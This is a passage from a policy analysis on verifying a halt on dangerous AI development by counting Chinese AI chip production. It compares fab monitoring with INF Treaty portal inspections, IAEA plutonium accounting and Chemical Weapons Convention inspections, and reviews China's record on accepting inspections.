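Satellites can find new fabs. Patel and colleagues used commercial images to show Pengjin's site opposite PXW and Pensun's beside SMIC. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* recommends watching for such construction. But images can't show what a factory makes, and China has many legitimate fabs. CSIS notes that some Chinese chipmakers have built plants explicitly intending to start at 28nm and move to more advanced chips later. A secret line inside one of those plants would need no new building.

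High power use would suggest a large fab but would not identify it. If processing a wafer took about 1,000 kilowatt-hours, a plant that started 10,000 wafers a month would draw around 14 megawatts on average. A line that processed 5,000 wafers a year would draw much less, although its cleanroom fans and chillers would have to run day and night. If it were built at an existing fab, the added power use might look like ordinary growth.

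Inspectors could use foreign records to track some supplies. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for each lithography step, comes mostly from abroad, and Chinese producers have less than 1 percent of the market for the types that SMIC's machines need, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. But at 2 milliliters per coat, 5,000 wafers would need as little as 800 liters a year, or about four standard drums. SMIC could divert that much from its regular orders without attracting much notice, so inspectors would have to compare photoresist use with the number of exposures at the declared fabs.

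Lithography machines are easier to track because there are few of them, but outside counts still differ. AI Futures Project estimates that China imported about 180 deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines between 2021 and 2024. The American Enterprise Institute infers that Chinese buyers acquired close to 90 immersion scanners, the most capable DUV type, in 2024 and that China's fleet numbers several hundred. Only ASML's delivery records would be accurate enough, since one missing scanner could supply a dangerous hidden line.

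Delivery records show only where a machine first went. Patel and colleagues warn that Chinese buyers can have tools sent to a warehouse and then move them to any fab. Maintenance visits can help inspectors track machines after delivery. Immersion scanners need specialized service about every six months, and ASML often sends its own engineers to do it. If ASML reported the scanner's serial number and location after each visit, inspectors could compare its reports with China's declaration twice a year.

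US policy could remove this source of evidence. The MATCH Act, which passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee on April 22, 2026, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, would prohibit servicing of immersion scanners at five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei. Its supporters want to reduce China's chip output, and it might do so, but it would also push more maintenance toward the third-party engineers and gray-market parts that Tom's Hardware reports Chinese fabs already use. The House Select Committee on the CCP lists gaps in servicing controls among the ways Chinese fabs keep restricted tools running. Negotiators of a halt agreement would have reason to permit official service on the condition that ASML reports each machine's location.

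People may be harder to hide than machines. A fab needs engineers with years of practical experience, as IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* explains, and China has a limited supply of them. A sudden transfer of SMIC's lithography staff could reveal a secret production line. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says interviews and whistleblower programs are suitable for checking claims about chip production. But a Chinese engineer who spoke to foreign inspectors would take a serious personal risk.

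### Scanners that ASML did not build

Tracking foreign equipment will become less useful as China makes more of its own. Tom's Hardware reports that domestic tools made up 35 percent of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier. The share was above 40 percent for etching and deposition, but only 18 percent for lithography, mostly machines for older chips and packaging. Since the end of 2025, fabs have had to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers.

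In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion scanners. Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. "Mass production" overstates the plan, which is to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers around 130 a year. The first machines are due to go to SMIC, CXMT and another foundry, Hua Hong, for testing. SMIC has also been testing an earlier scanner since September 2025, according to TrendForce. That scanner came from Yuliangsheng, one of the companies whose engineers joined the project.

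There is reason for caution about Aishengna's machines, because nobody has shown one in public or published its speed or accuracy. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* also points out that earlier rumors of Chinese lithography advances proved false and that SMIC's 7nm chips depended on stockpiled ASML scanners. Some of the machines' critical components come from Japan, so for now foreign suppliers' records could help inspectors estimate how many scanners Aishengna builds.

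Shortly before the July reports, AI Futures Project expected Chinese immersion scanners to reach large-scale commercial 7nm production only in the mid-2030s. One method used ASML's history, judging that China's best scanner in 2025 matched ASML's technology of 2007. ASML needed eight years from that point to build a scanner capable of 7nm work, and TSMC began commercial 7nm production three years later. At that pace, China would reach the same milestones in 2033 and 2036. A second method, based on the development of the whole industry, gave a range of 2032 to 2038. Chinese engineers could move faster because they know which approaches worked and can take apart ASML machines, or slower because their component suppliers have less experience.

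Five test machines do not contradict that forecast, but commercial production is the wrong milestone for verification, because domestic scanners could undermine tracking years before they made SMIC competitive. A company that sells chips needs fast, reliable scanners with good yields, but a government that wanted a few thousand hidden wafers could accept slow machines and throw most of the dies away.

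China's EUV program is further behind. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* relays Reuters' account of a prototype in Shenzhen that former ASML engineers helped build. The team completed it in early 2025, and it fills nearly an entire factory floor. It generates EUV light but has not produced a working chip. Beijing wants chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. AI Futures Project's estimates for large-scale commercial EUV production run from 2037 to 2044.

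Evidence from October 2026 still suggests a long wait for Chinese EUV machines. Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China is developing them but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) reports that Landau Flint, a startup with funding from SMIC's investment arm, showed a prototype EUV light source in Shanghai that month. The startup's low-power model produces a little over 15 watts, while commercial machines need hundreds. Company staff expected series production to take another three to five years.

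The Shenzhen project also shows that a large lithography effort can stay out of public view for a while, though people with inside knowledge eventually revealed this one. The project reportedly involves more than 3,000 researchers, yet the public did not learn about the prototype until Reuters described it in December 2025, months after its completion. Intelligence agencies may have known earlier.

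Domestic DUV scanners matter sooner to a halt agreement than domestic EUV scanners, because SMIC already makes Ascend dies with DUV. Inspectors would need a register of immersion scanners. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that tracking chipmaking equipment would help as forbidden training runs become smaller. For domestic machines, the register would have to start at Aishengna's factory. Inspectors could record five scanners a year there without much difficulty if they arrived before Aishengna had delivered many machines that nobody outside China had counted.

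## How rivals have counted production before

No government has ever let a rival count the chips its factories make. The nearest precedents come from nuclear arms control. American inspectors watched the gate of a Soviet missile factory for years, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked inspectorate, checks most countries' accounts of their plutonium and uranium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure in the strongest version of either system, and concludes that, with substantial preparation, checking AI chips would be no harder than inspections that states have already accepted. But that argument is mainly about chips in use. For factories, the two precedents suggest quite different methods.

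### The gate at Votkinsk

In December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union could still make the longer-range SS-25, whose first stage looked like that of the banned SS-20. A plant in Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometers from Moscow, assembled both missiles and shipped them in canisters of similar size and weight. American negotiators worried that an SS-20 could leave the plant inside an SS-25 canister.

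The treaty therefore let the United States watch the plant's exits around the clock for 13 years. The Soviet Union received the same right at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Each side could station up to 30 resident inspectors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official US history. The first 24 Americans and 21 Soviets arrived on July 2, 1988. Inspectors could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant.

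Every vehicle at Votkinsk that was long enough to carry an SS-20 had to leave through one portal, which had one rail line and one road. Soviet officials gave the inspectors at least 30 minutes' notice and declared whether the vehicle contained a missile. If they said it didn't, the inspectors looked inside. If they said it did, the inspectors measured the missile's canister and could X-ray the contents. They could also have canisters opened up to eight times a year. The inspectors were looking for a 20-centimeter difference in the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 meters on an SS-20 and 3.07 meters on an SS-25.

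The treaty also gave inspectors the right to weigh vehicles, but the two governments set this aside in December 1989. Their *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* states that vehicles "shall not be weighed" at either site, though either government could ask to bring back weighing with six months' notice. Inspectors at Votkinsk could instead look inside every railcar or truck with a cargo section at least 14 meters long. At Magna, the Soviets also did without X-rays. The Federation of American Scientists reports that 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left that plant each week, and that the Soviet inspectors at first checked large cargoes with a tape measure and a fixed rod.

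Votkinsk's monthly inspection reports had to include the number of vehicles declared to contain a large missile. The United States therefore got a running count of SS-25s leaving the plant, although the treaty did not limit them. The monitoring lasted the full 13 years, until 2001, and American inspectors remained at Votkinsk under a later treaty, START, until 2009.

### The dispute over the X-ray machine

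The treaty called for a permanent monitoring system within six months, but the American X-ray machine, CargoScan, took until 1990. Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents, finish its buildings, and then approve the equipment and operating procedures, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Until then, the inspectors measured canisters from the outside and relied on the eight openings a year. If one canister in ten had contained an SS-20, inspectors would have had about a 57 percent chance of finding at least one in eight random openings.

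In late February 1990 Soviet officials objected to CargoScan's data storage, operating procedures and radiation safety. On March 1 they declared a railcar with a missile inside, and the American site commander asked to scan it. The Soviets refused, so both sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building under constant American observation. On March 9 the Soviets moved it out unscanned, and two more missiles followed the same day. The commander protested but was able to have the first canister opened for a visual check. Secretary of State James Baker then complained to his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze. Lifflander (2015) calls the first missile's departure a rare low point in carrying out the treaty.

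The Soviets were mainly concerned about secrecy and wanted to be sure that the machine would not photograph more of the missile than it needed to establish the dimensions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990). The memorandum already limited the image to the second stage plus 25 centimeters at one end and 7 at the other. Soviet staff could place radiation detectors on the railcar to check where the beam had fallen, and if the image covered too much, the Americans had to erase it and scan again. Experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on technical and operating changes that kept the machine effective. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the machine was scanning railcars by the end of March.

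The settlement is encouraging for chip inspections because it shows that rivals can agree on an instrument that reveals one fact and hides the rest. A camera that records the outline of dies on a wafer but not their circuits would follow the same principle. The delay is less encouraging, since CargoScan came into use 21 months after the first inspectors arrived. At the rate Epoch AI expects for 2026, Huawei would make about 2.6 million Ascends in that time. Under the draft halt agreement, production would stop for as long as such a dispute lasted. The treaty could avoid this by guaranteeing a cruder check, like the eight openings a year at Votkinsk. Inspectors could, for example, count sealed wafer carriers by hand until both sides accept the better equipment.

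### Why inspectors could stay outside

Gate monitoring worked because a missile is large and the Soviet Union did not make many. Most vehicles were too small to carry an SS-20, so inspectors could ignore them. They only had to confirm that each large object leaving the plant was not an SS-20, and did not have to reconcile what went into the plant with what came out.

The treaty covered far fewer items than a count of chip production would. The Soviet Union declared 826 intermediate-range and 926 shorter-range missiles. The United States made an honest mistake in its own count, first declaring 689 intermediate-range missiles and then correcting the total to 695 before the treaty took effect. That was an error of almost 1 percent in a list of fewer than 700 very large objects. Chinese officials compiling a register of millions of chips, dies and memory stacks would surely make mistakes too,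 and a chip treaty would need a way to correct them without treating each one as a violation.

Inspectors at a gate also cannot tell what left before they arrived. In March 1990 it emerged that East Germany had 24 SS-23 missiles, a type assembled at Votkinsk and banned by the treaty. Moscow maintained that it had transferred them before the treaty took effect and did not have to declare them, but Washington found this explanation unsatisfactory. Huawei could create the same problem by moving finished Ascends to an undeclared warehouse before an agreement began, since no later count at the factory would find them.

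Inspectors at Magna could ignore any cargo shorter than 3.25 meters, but chips are so small that inspectors at SMIC would have to search cars, bags and pockets. If each packed Ascend takes up a fifth of a liter, the 140 that the draft's ceiling could allow in a year would fit in a 28-liter suitcase. Chips take up even less space as wafers. At a 40 percent yield, one carrier of 25 wafers holds enough good Ascend 950 dies for about 700 chips before packaging losses.

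Searching everyone would still not establish how many chips were made, because plants routinely ship chips out. Huawei's expected output for 2026 averages about 4,100 Ascend chips a day, and SMIC also ships large numbers of phone processors. Inspectors at the gate could check the seals and numbers on outgoing cases, but they would need records from inside the plant to know how many cases there should be.

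### Accounting for plutonium

The IAEA's method is closer to what inspecting a chip factory would require, because its inspectors enter plants and check material balances. Under nonproliferation treaties, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors then check these declarations with measurements, review the layout of each plant and install surveillance.

The basic unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear bomb. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The plutonium figure is higher than the roughly 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb because it allows for losses during manufacture.

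For each accounting period, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Accounting for plutonium is easy at an ordinary power reactor, because it stays inside numbered fuel assemblies that inspectors can count. At a reprocessing plant, workers chop up spent fuel and dissolve it in acid to extract the plutonium. Operators must then estimate the amount from the volume and concentration of liquids in tanks. Some material also sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is almost never zero, even if nobody has stolen anything.

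Japan's Rokkasho plant has a design capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing roughly 8,000 kilograms of plutonium. Suppose it begins a year with 300 kilograms in process, receives 8,000, ships 7,950 and ends with 290. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is 60 kilograms, more than seven significant quantities. But if the measurements have a standard error of 1 percent of throughput, or 80 kilograms, measurement error alone could explain the discrepancy.

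Inspectors have to set their alarm high enough to avoid constant false accusations. The usual statistical formula for a yearly balance gives:

- Standard error: 1% of 8,000 kg = 80 kg, or 10 significant quantities
- Alarm level, for a 5% chance of a false alarm: 1.65 × 80 = 132 kg
- Loss that would set off the alarm 95% of the time: 3.3 × 80 = 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities

More frequent accounting helps somewhat. In one month the plant would process about 667 kilograms, so the standard error would be 6.7 kilograms and inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 22 kilograms. That is still almost three significant quantities, and an operator could take less than that every month. If the monthly errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the standard error for the year would be only 23 kilograms. But a badly calibrated tank produces the same error each month, and those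 errors add up to 80 kilograms again.

These difficulties have occurred in practice. In 2003 Japan announced that the accounts of its smaller reprocessing plant at Tokai were short by 206 kilograms of plutonium after about 25 years of operation. A review reduced the figure to 59 kilograms by revising estimates of how much had gone into waste or decayed. There was no evidence of theft, but the remaining gap was equal to about seven significant quantities.

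### What seals and cameras add

Because measurement cannot rule out the theft of a bomb's worth of plutonium, the IAEA also relies on containment and surveillance. Containment means physical barriers, such as thick concrete walls and locked containers, that limit the routes plutonium could take out of the plant. Inspectors check the plant's design for hidden pipes, ideally during construction. They put numbered seals on containers and valves, and use cameras to monitor places where material could be moved. Radiation detectors at the exits can pick up plutonium being carried out.

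These measures give inspectors another reason to believe that a shortfall is a measurement error, since removing plutonium from the plant would probably have broken a seal or been caught on camera. They also save work, because inspectors don't need to remeasure the contents of a container whose seal is intact. However, they don't make the accounts more exact, and nobody can say precisely how much plutonium a set of cameras would miss. If a camera fails, inspectors may also have to measure everything again.

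Containment would be easier at a chip factory than at a reprocessing plant in some ways, because cleanrooms already have few entrances and wafers travel in closed carriers. But it would also be harder because a technician can safely pick up a finished die, whereas most of the material in a reprocessing plant is too radioactive for people to approach. Inspectors at SMIC would need cameras wherever workers can open a carrier, and those cameras would record more of the process than SMIC might want to show.

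Accounting can also miss undeclared sites entirely. The IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, according to Baker, and that failure persuaded governments to strengthen the rules. Under the newer rules, inspectors can investigate suspect sites more easily, and they use tips from national intelligence agencies. Similarly, inspectors could not find a fab missing from China's declaration by checking SMIC's books, even if those books were perfect.

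Baker finds it encouraging that strong inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. Nonproliferation inspections began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. Chip inspections could likewise begin at a few packaging plants and expand. But starting with a weak system would be risky under a halt, because governments may tighten it only after someone has nearly defeated it, as the Iraqi case shows.

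### Reconstructing past production

Inspectors sometimes have to establish how much a factory made before they were allowed in. For plutonium, the reactor itself keeps a physical record. The physicist Steve Fetter described the approach in 1993 as nuclear archaeology. In a reactor with a graphite core, the neutrons that turn uranium into plutonium also change traces of other elements in the graphite. Boron-10, for example, absorbs neutrons readily while boron-11 hardly does, so the ratio between them falls in a predictable way:

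R = R₀ × exp(−σΦ)

R₀ is the natural ratio, R is the ratio in the sample, σ measures how readily boron-10 absorbs neutrons, and Φ is the total number of neutrons that have passed through each unit of area. Rearranging gives Φ = ln(R₀/R) ÷ σ. Analysts don't need to know how much boron the graphite originally contained, because the natural ratio is almost the same everywhere. They take samples from different parts of the core, measure elements that change more slowly if the boron-10 has run out, and use a model of the reactor to calculate the plutonium output. American scientists tested the method in the 1990s at Trawsfynydd, a power station in Wales, and came within a few percent of the recorded output.

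An error of a few percent is impressively small, but it can still amount to many bombs. Even the producer's own records may be no more accurate. In 1996 the United States published an account of the 111.4 tonnes of plutonium it had made or acquired since the 1940s, and 2.8 tonnes, or 350 significant quantities, were unaccounted for. If Huawei's records had the same gap, about 2.5 percent, for its 2024 and 2025 output, more than 30,000 Ascends would be unaccounted for.

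Wear on chipmaking tools is poorer evidence of past production than the graphite in a reactor. A lithography scanner's laser wears out with use, and its control system records how many pulses it has fired. If inspectors trusted that counter, they could estimate how many wafers the scanner had exposed. But SMIC replaces worn parts during normal maintenance, while the graphite in most reactors stays in place for life. More importantly, the laser wears the same way whether the pattern is a phone processor or an Ascend. If SMIC started 45,000 wafers a month and wear showed the total to within 5 percent, the estimate could be off by 2,250 wafers a month, enough to make about 620,000 Ascend 950s a year at the yields assumed earlier.

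Production records are more promising, because fab software logs each batch and what it contains. South Africa set a precedent when it opened its enrichment plant's operating records to the IAEA after giving up its nuclear weapons. The IAEA found that the plant's probable output was consistent with the declared stock of highly enriched uranium. But South Africa wanted to prove that it had disarmed. A government that wanted to keep a hidden reserve could edit its records, so inspectors would have to compare SMIC's logs with maintenance reports, customers' receipts, and deliveries of blank wafers and chemicals.

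North Korea shows how a state can destroy evidence of past production. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times. In 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors preserve the information they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history. A fab's old logs would be much easier to destroy. Huawei and SMIC could therefore deposit sealed copies of their records, or at least cryptographic fingerprints of them, early in negotiations, long before any inspector was allowed to read them.

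The chips may hold better evidence than the tools. Many manufacturers write each die's batch, wafer number and position on the wafer into one-time fuses. If Huawei does this, inspectors could read the numbers from installed chips and compare them with SMIC's list of wafers. Under the same assumptions, a typical wafer of Ascend 950 dies would yield about 23 finished chips. If inspectors read one installed chip in ten at random, they would have about a 91 percent chance of finding at least one chip from any given wafer, provided all its chips were in declared data centers. A chip from an unlisted wafer would show that SMIC's list was incomplete. But the method would miss any wafer whose entire output was hidden.

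### Missiles, plutonium and chips

The table compares what inspectors would count in each case. The chip figures use Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei in 2026 and the draft's ceiling.

| | INF missiles | Plutonium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1,752 Soviet missiles declared | About 8,000 kg a year at a plant like Rokkasho | 1.5 million Ascends a year |
| Smallest amount that matters | One missile | 8 kg, or 0.1% of throughput | About 80 H100-equivalents, or 0.009% of output |
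| How inspectors count | One by one | By measuring mass | One by one |
| Detection in a closed container | Size and X-rays | Radiation | X-rays, but hard to tell from other chips |
| Useful life | Decades | Thousands of years | A few years |

Relative to throughput, the target for chips is about 11 times stricter than the one for plutonium, which the IAEA already cannot meet by measurement alone. But chips can be counted individually. An operator whose accounts are missing 60 kilograms of plutonium can plausibly blame a tank gauge, whereas if 60 numbered dies are missing, inspectors can look up when each one last appeared in the records and ask the people who handled it. The main uncertainty comes earlier, when SMIC decides which dies work, and inspectors can reduce it by retesting the dies SMIC scraps.

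Chips are much harder to detect than nuclear material because they don't give off radiation. Detectors at a door can pick up plutonium, and nuclear work often leaves particles that inspectors can find years later by swiping surfaces with a cloth. An unpowered Ascend chip emits nothing, and thousands of them would leave no trace in a warehouse after being removed.

Chips also lose their value quickly, while plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Old counting errors therefore matter less over time, because hidden chips break down and Huawei may not be able to replace them without attracting attention. But this advantage would last only if the halt also slowed progress in algorithms. If 5 percent of a hidden stock failed each year, about 86 percent would still work after three years. With the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms that Scher and colleagues cite, the remaining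 chips could do about 23 times as much as the whole stock could at the start.

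## Inspections of its industry that China has accepted or refused

Seals, cameras and factory logs help only where a government lets inspectors in. China has let them into its chemical industry since the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took effect in 1997. The treaty is probably the closest precedent for inspecting Chinese chip factories, because it covers commercial plants whose ordinary products and equipment a government could put to a banned use. China's record on nuclear inspections is more mixed, and in 2021 it refused a second round of an international inquiry into the origins of Covid-19.

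### Inspectors at chemical plants

The CWC sorts chemicals into schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin, which have almost no other use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could go into weapons but also have limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Governments must declare the plants that handle these chemicals above set quantities. They must also declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of most other organic chemicals, because their equipment could also make weapons.

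Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then visit some of the declared plants. They give 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and can stay for up to four days. For the other commercial plants, they give five days' notice and normally stay for one day. They compare the plant with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals.

China declared 1,347 facilities in 2016, or 26 percent of the world total, according to its official compliance report, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*. By the end of that year the OPCW had carried out 467 inspections in China, 107 of them concerning weapons that Japanese forces abandoned there during the Second World War. China (2023) reported another 75 industry inspections between 2018 and 2022, and China (2025) put the running total at more than 500. These figures are roughly consistent, but China Daily's figure of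 593 industrial inspections by about 2022 is higher than they imply and probably includes visits to the abandoned weapons.

Most of these plants are rarely inspected. In 2016 China received 28 industry inspections, 8 of them at Schedule 2 plants. The other 20 were at Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants, and were the most the treaty allows in one country each year for those two categories combined. At that rate, an average Chinese facility would be inspected once every 48 years, although inspectors return to Schedule 2 plants more often. A production count at SMIC would need inspectors or their instruments in the building every day. China's acceptance of the CWC therefore shows that it will open commercial plants to foreigners, but provides little evidence of whether it would tolerate a constant presence.

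China has come closest to accepting constant monitoring at the sites where Japan destroys its old chemical weapons. OPCW (2024) describes on-site inspectors, recording equipment and document reviews at Haerbaling, in northeastern China. But the inspectors there check work that Japan must pay for and that China wants done.

China has built a large bureaucracy to meet its CWC duties. The State Council issued regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, before the treaty took effect, and the government has since amended the detailed rules. *China's National Defense in 2008* describes implementation offices at central and local levels, and a 2025 white paper published by China Daily describes a standing group of ministries that coordinates the work. Officials compiled a catalogue of around 9,000 organic chemicals, checked it with the OPCW and gave it to companies to help them declare correctly.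 A chip treaty would need something similar, such as an agreed list of the die designs that count as AI chips.

Even with such guides, honest declarations contain mistakes. China notes that production capacity for Schedule 2 chemicals is among the items governments most often declare wrongly. Import and export figures also don't match, because countries compile them differently. Inspectors comparing Chinese chip records with foreign ones should expect both problems.

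Relations with the inspectors have been tense at times. In 2022 the OPCW's director-general blamed China for problems with inspections during the pandemic. China (2022) replied that the criticism did not match the facts and asked the OPCW to respect its Covid controls. China later opened five temporary entry points and received inspectors during official holidays to reduce the backlog. It has also asked for simpler procedures, less disruption to production and fewer visits to plants that make certain flame retardants. In none of these complaints did China object to inspection in principle.

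### Challenge inspections and managed access

The CWC also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if at least 31 of its 41 members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope. Under the draft halt agreement, China could block a challenge inspection by itself. China has therefore already formally accepted a stronger inspection right than the draft contains. But no government has requested a challenge inspection under the CWC, so nobody knows whether China would open a military site or a sensitive laboratory.

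A country that receives a challenge inspection can protect unrelated secrets through managed access. Its officials may put away documents, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to the substances the treaty lists. They may also have inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If they refuse to show something, they must make every reasonable effort to prove in another way that it does not violate the treaty.

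The time limits would work badly for chips. The host can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country. Inspectors may check trucks that leave in the meantime, but they have no right to search staff or private cars, and chips are easy to hide on a person or in a car.

During negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, Chinese diplomats argued for tighter control over requests for challenge inspections to prevent abuse. When China signed the treaty in January 1993, it declared that nobody should use these inspections to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. It also called for the abolition of export controls that were inconsistent with the treaty. Later that year, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Saudi officials searched it with American advisers and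 found none, and Washington refused to apologize. China raised similar concerns in its *Position Paper* (2008) on challenge inspection, urging governments to try consultation first and calling for penalties against any that abuse the right to inspect.

China joined anyway, partly because staying out would have been expensive for a country with a growing chemical industry. The treaty bans members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members and restricts trade in Schedule 3 chemicals. Joining also meant that Japan had to provide the money and expertise to destroy the weapons it had left in China, under a rule on abandoned weapons that Chinese negotiators had insisted on.

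The United States made the treaty less reciprocal. A 1998 US law allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis. The United States also submitted its industry declarations in 2000, about three years late, so inspectors visited plants in other countries before they could visit American ones. China has kept accepting inspections despite this. But if Congress attached a similar exception to a chip treaty, China could claim one too, and SMIC would be an obvious place to use it.

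### Nuclear sites, plutonium and warheads

China's nuclear obligations are much lighter. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes five nuclear-armed states, and none of them has to accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material. Each has instead made a voluntary offer, choosing which civilian facilities the IAEA may inspect. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) lists 30 such facilities, including power reactors, research reactors and a uranium enrichment plant. The IAEA selects only some of them for inspection, and China can take facilities off the list.

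In 2002 China became the first of the five nuclear-weapon states to bring an Additional Protocol into force. In most countries, such a protocol gives inspectors the wider access that governments introduced after the failure in Iraq. China's version mainly requires it to report its nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks states' nuclear commitments, therefore lists China's protocol as only partial. The protocol gives the IAEA no general right to search for undeclared Chinese plants. A similar arrangement for chips would let Beijing choose which fabs inspectors could see, which would defeat the purpose of a count.

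China has stopped filing voluntary reports on its civilian plutonium. Under guidelines from the late 1990s, nine countries agreed to send the IAEA yearly figures for their civilian stocks. China's last report, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017), listed 40.9 kilograms at the end of 2016, enough for about five bombs by the IAEA's measure. As of March 2, 2026, China had not filed reports for any of the eight years since, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). The United States also skipped a year but then resumed reporting.

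The Sasakawa Peace Foundation points out that China was expanding its ability to separate plutonium during the same period. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Beijing wanted to hide how much plutonium it could use for weapons. China faced few consequences for stopping its declarations, because the guidelines carry no penalty. If a chip treaty relied on voluntary declarations, China could stop making them just when its chip production became large enough to matter.

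China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio claimed in February 2026 that it had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads, according to AP's *Kremlin says Russia and US agree that quick nuclear arms are talks* (2026). Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* cites estimates by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* of about 3,700 American warheads and 5,400 Russian ones.

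China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that it would not be "fair, reasonable, or realistic" to ask China to join disarmament talks with two much larger powers. It argues that transparency should be voluntary and that disclosing sensitive information can undermine stability. This argument has military merit, because a country with few missiles depends more on an enemy not knowing where they all are. The same disclosure would therefore harm China more than the United States.

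However, Beijing does not reject verification in general. It says that methods should be balanced, non-discriminatory, and designed for a specific treaty rather than based on a universal template. It has also agreed to host 11 stations and a laboratory for the worldwide monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, and has finished all but one station. The stations detect explosions without giving foreigners access to weapons laboratories, and they are a modest precedent for placing monitoring instruments in China.

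### Arms control talks with Washington

The United States and China discussed nuclear arms control on November 6, 2023, but China declined another round. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) reports that in July 2024 China's Foreign Ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan and said talks could continue only if Washington respected China's "core interests". *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (Kulacki, 2024) suggests that disappointing earlier discussions may have been another reason. A dispute over Taiwan could likewise give Beijing grounds to stop inspections that depended on bilateral consent.

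China's position shifted somewhat in 2026. In February, its disarmament ambassador said that it would not join new three-way negotiations at that stage, according to Reuters' *Official* (2026). In October, CNN reported that Washington had discussed reciprocal visits to nuclear test sites and that China had proposed that the two countries visit each other's weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied making that proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Soon afterward, the Chinese embassy in Washington said that talks were possible if the United States created the right conditions, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

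On November 19, Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no limits on weapons and no steps toward such limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi's own statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. But Trump said China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons, so China may not have dropped the demand. ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* notes that Beijing has barely any nuclear risk agreements with Washington, though it voluntarily announced two submarine missile tests in advance.

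### The second phase of the Covid-19 inquiry

An international team from the World Health Organization (WHO) arrived in Wuhan in January 2021, under an agreement made with China the previous July. It visited nine facilities, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to Xinhua's *China urges tracing COVID-19 origin in multiple countries* (2021), Chinese experts showed the team data on 174 early COVID-19 cases and analyzed it with them, but did not hand over the raw data, citing patients' privacy. In their joint study, the two sides rated a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely" as the origin of the virus.

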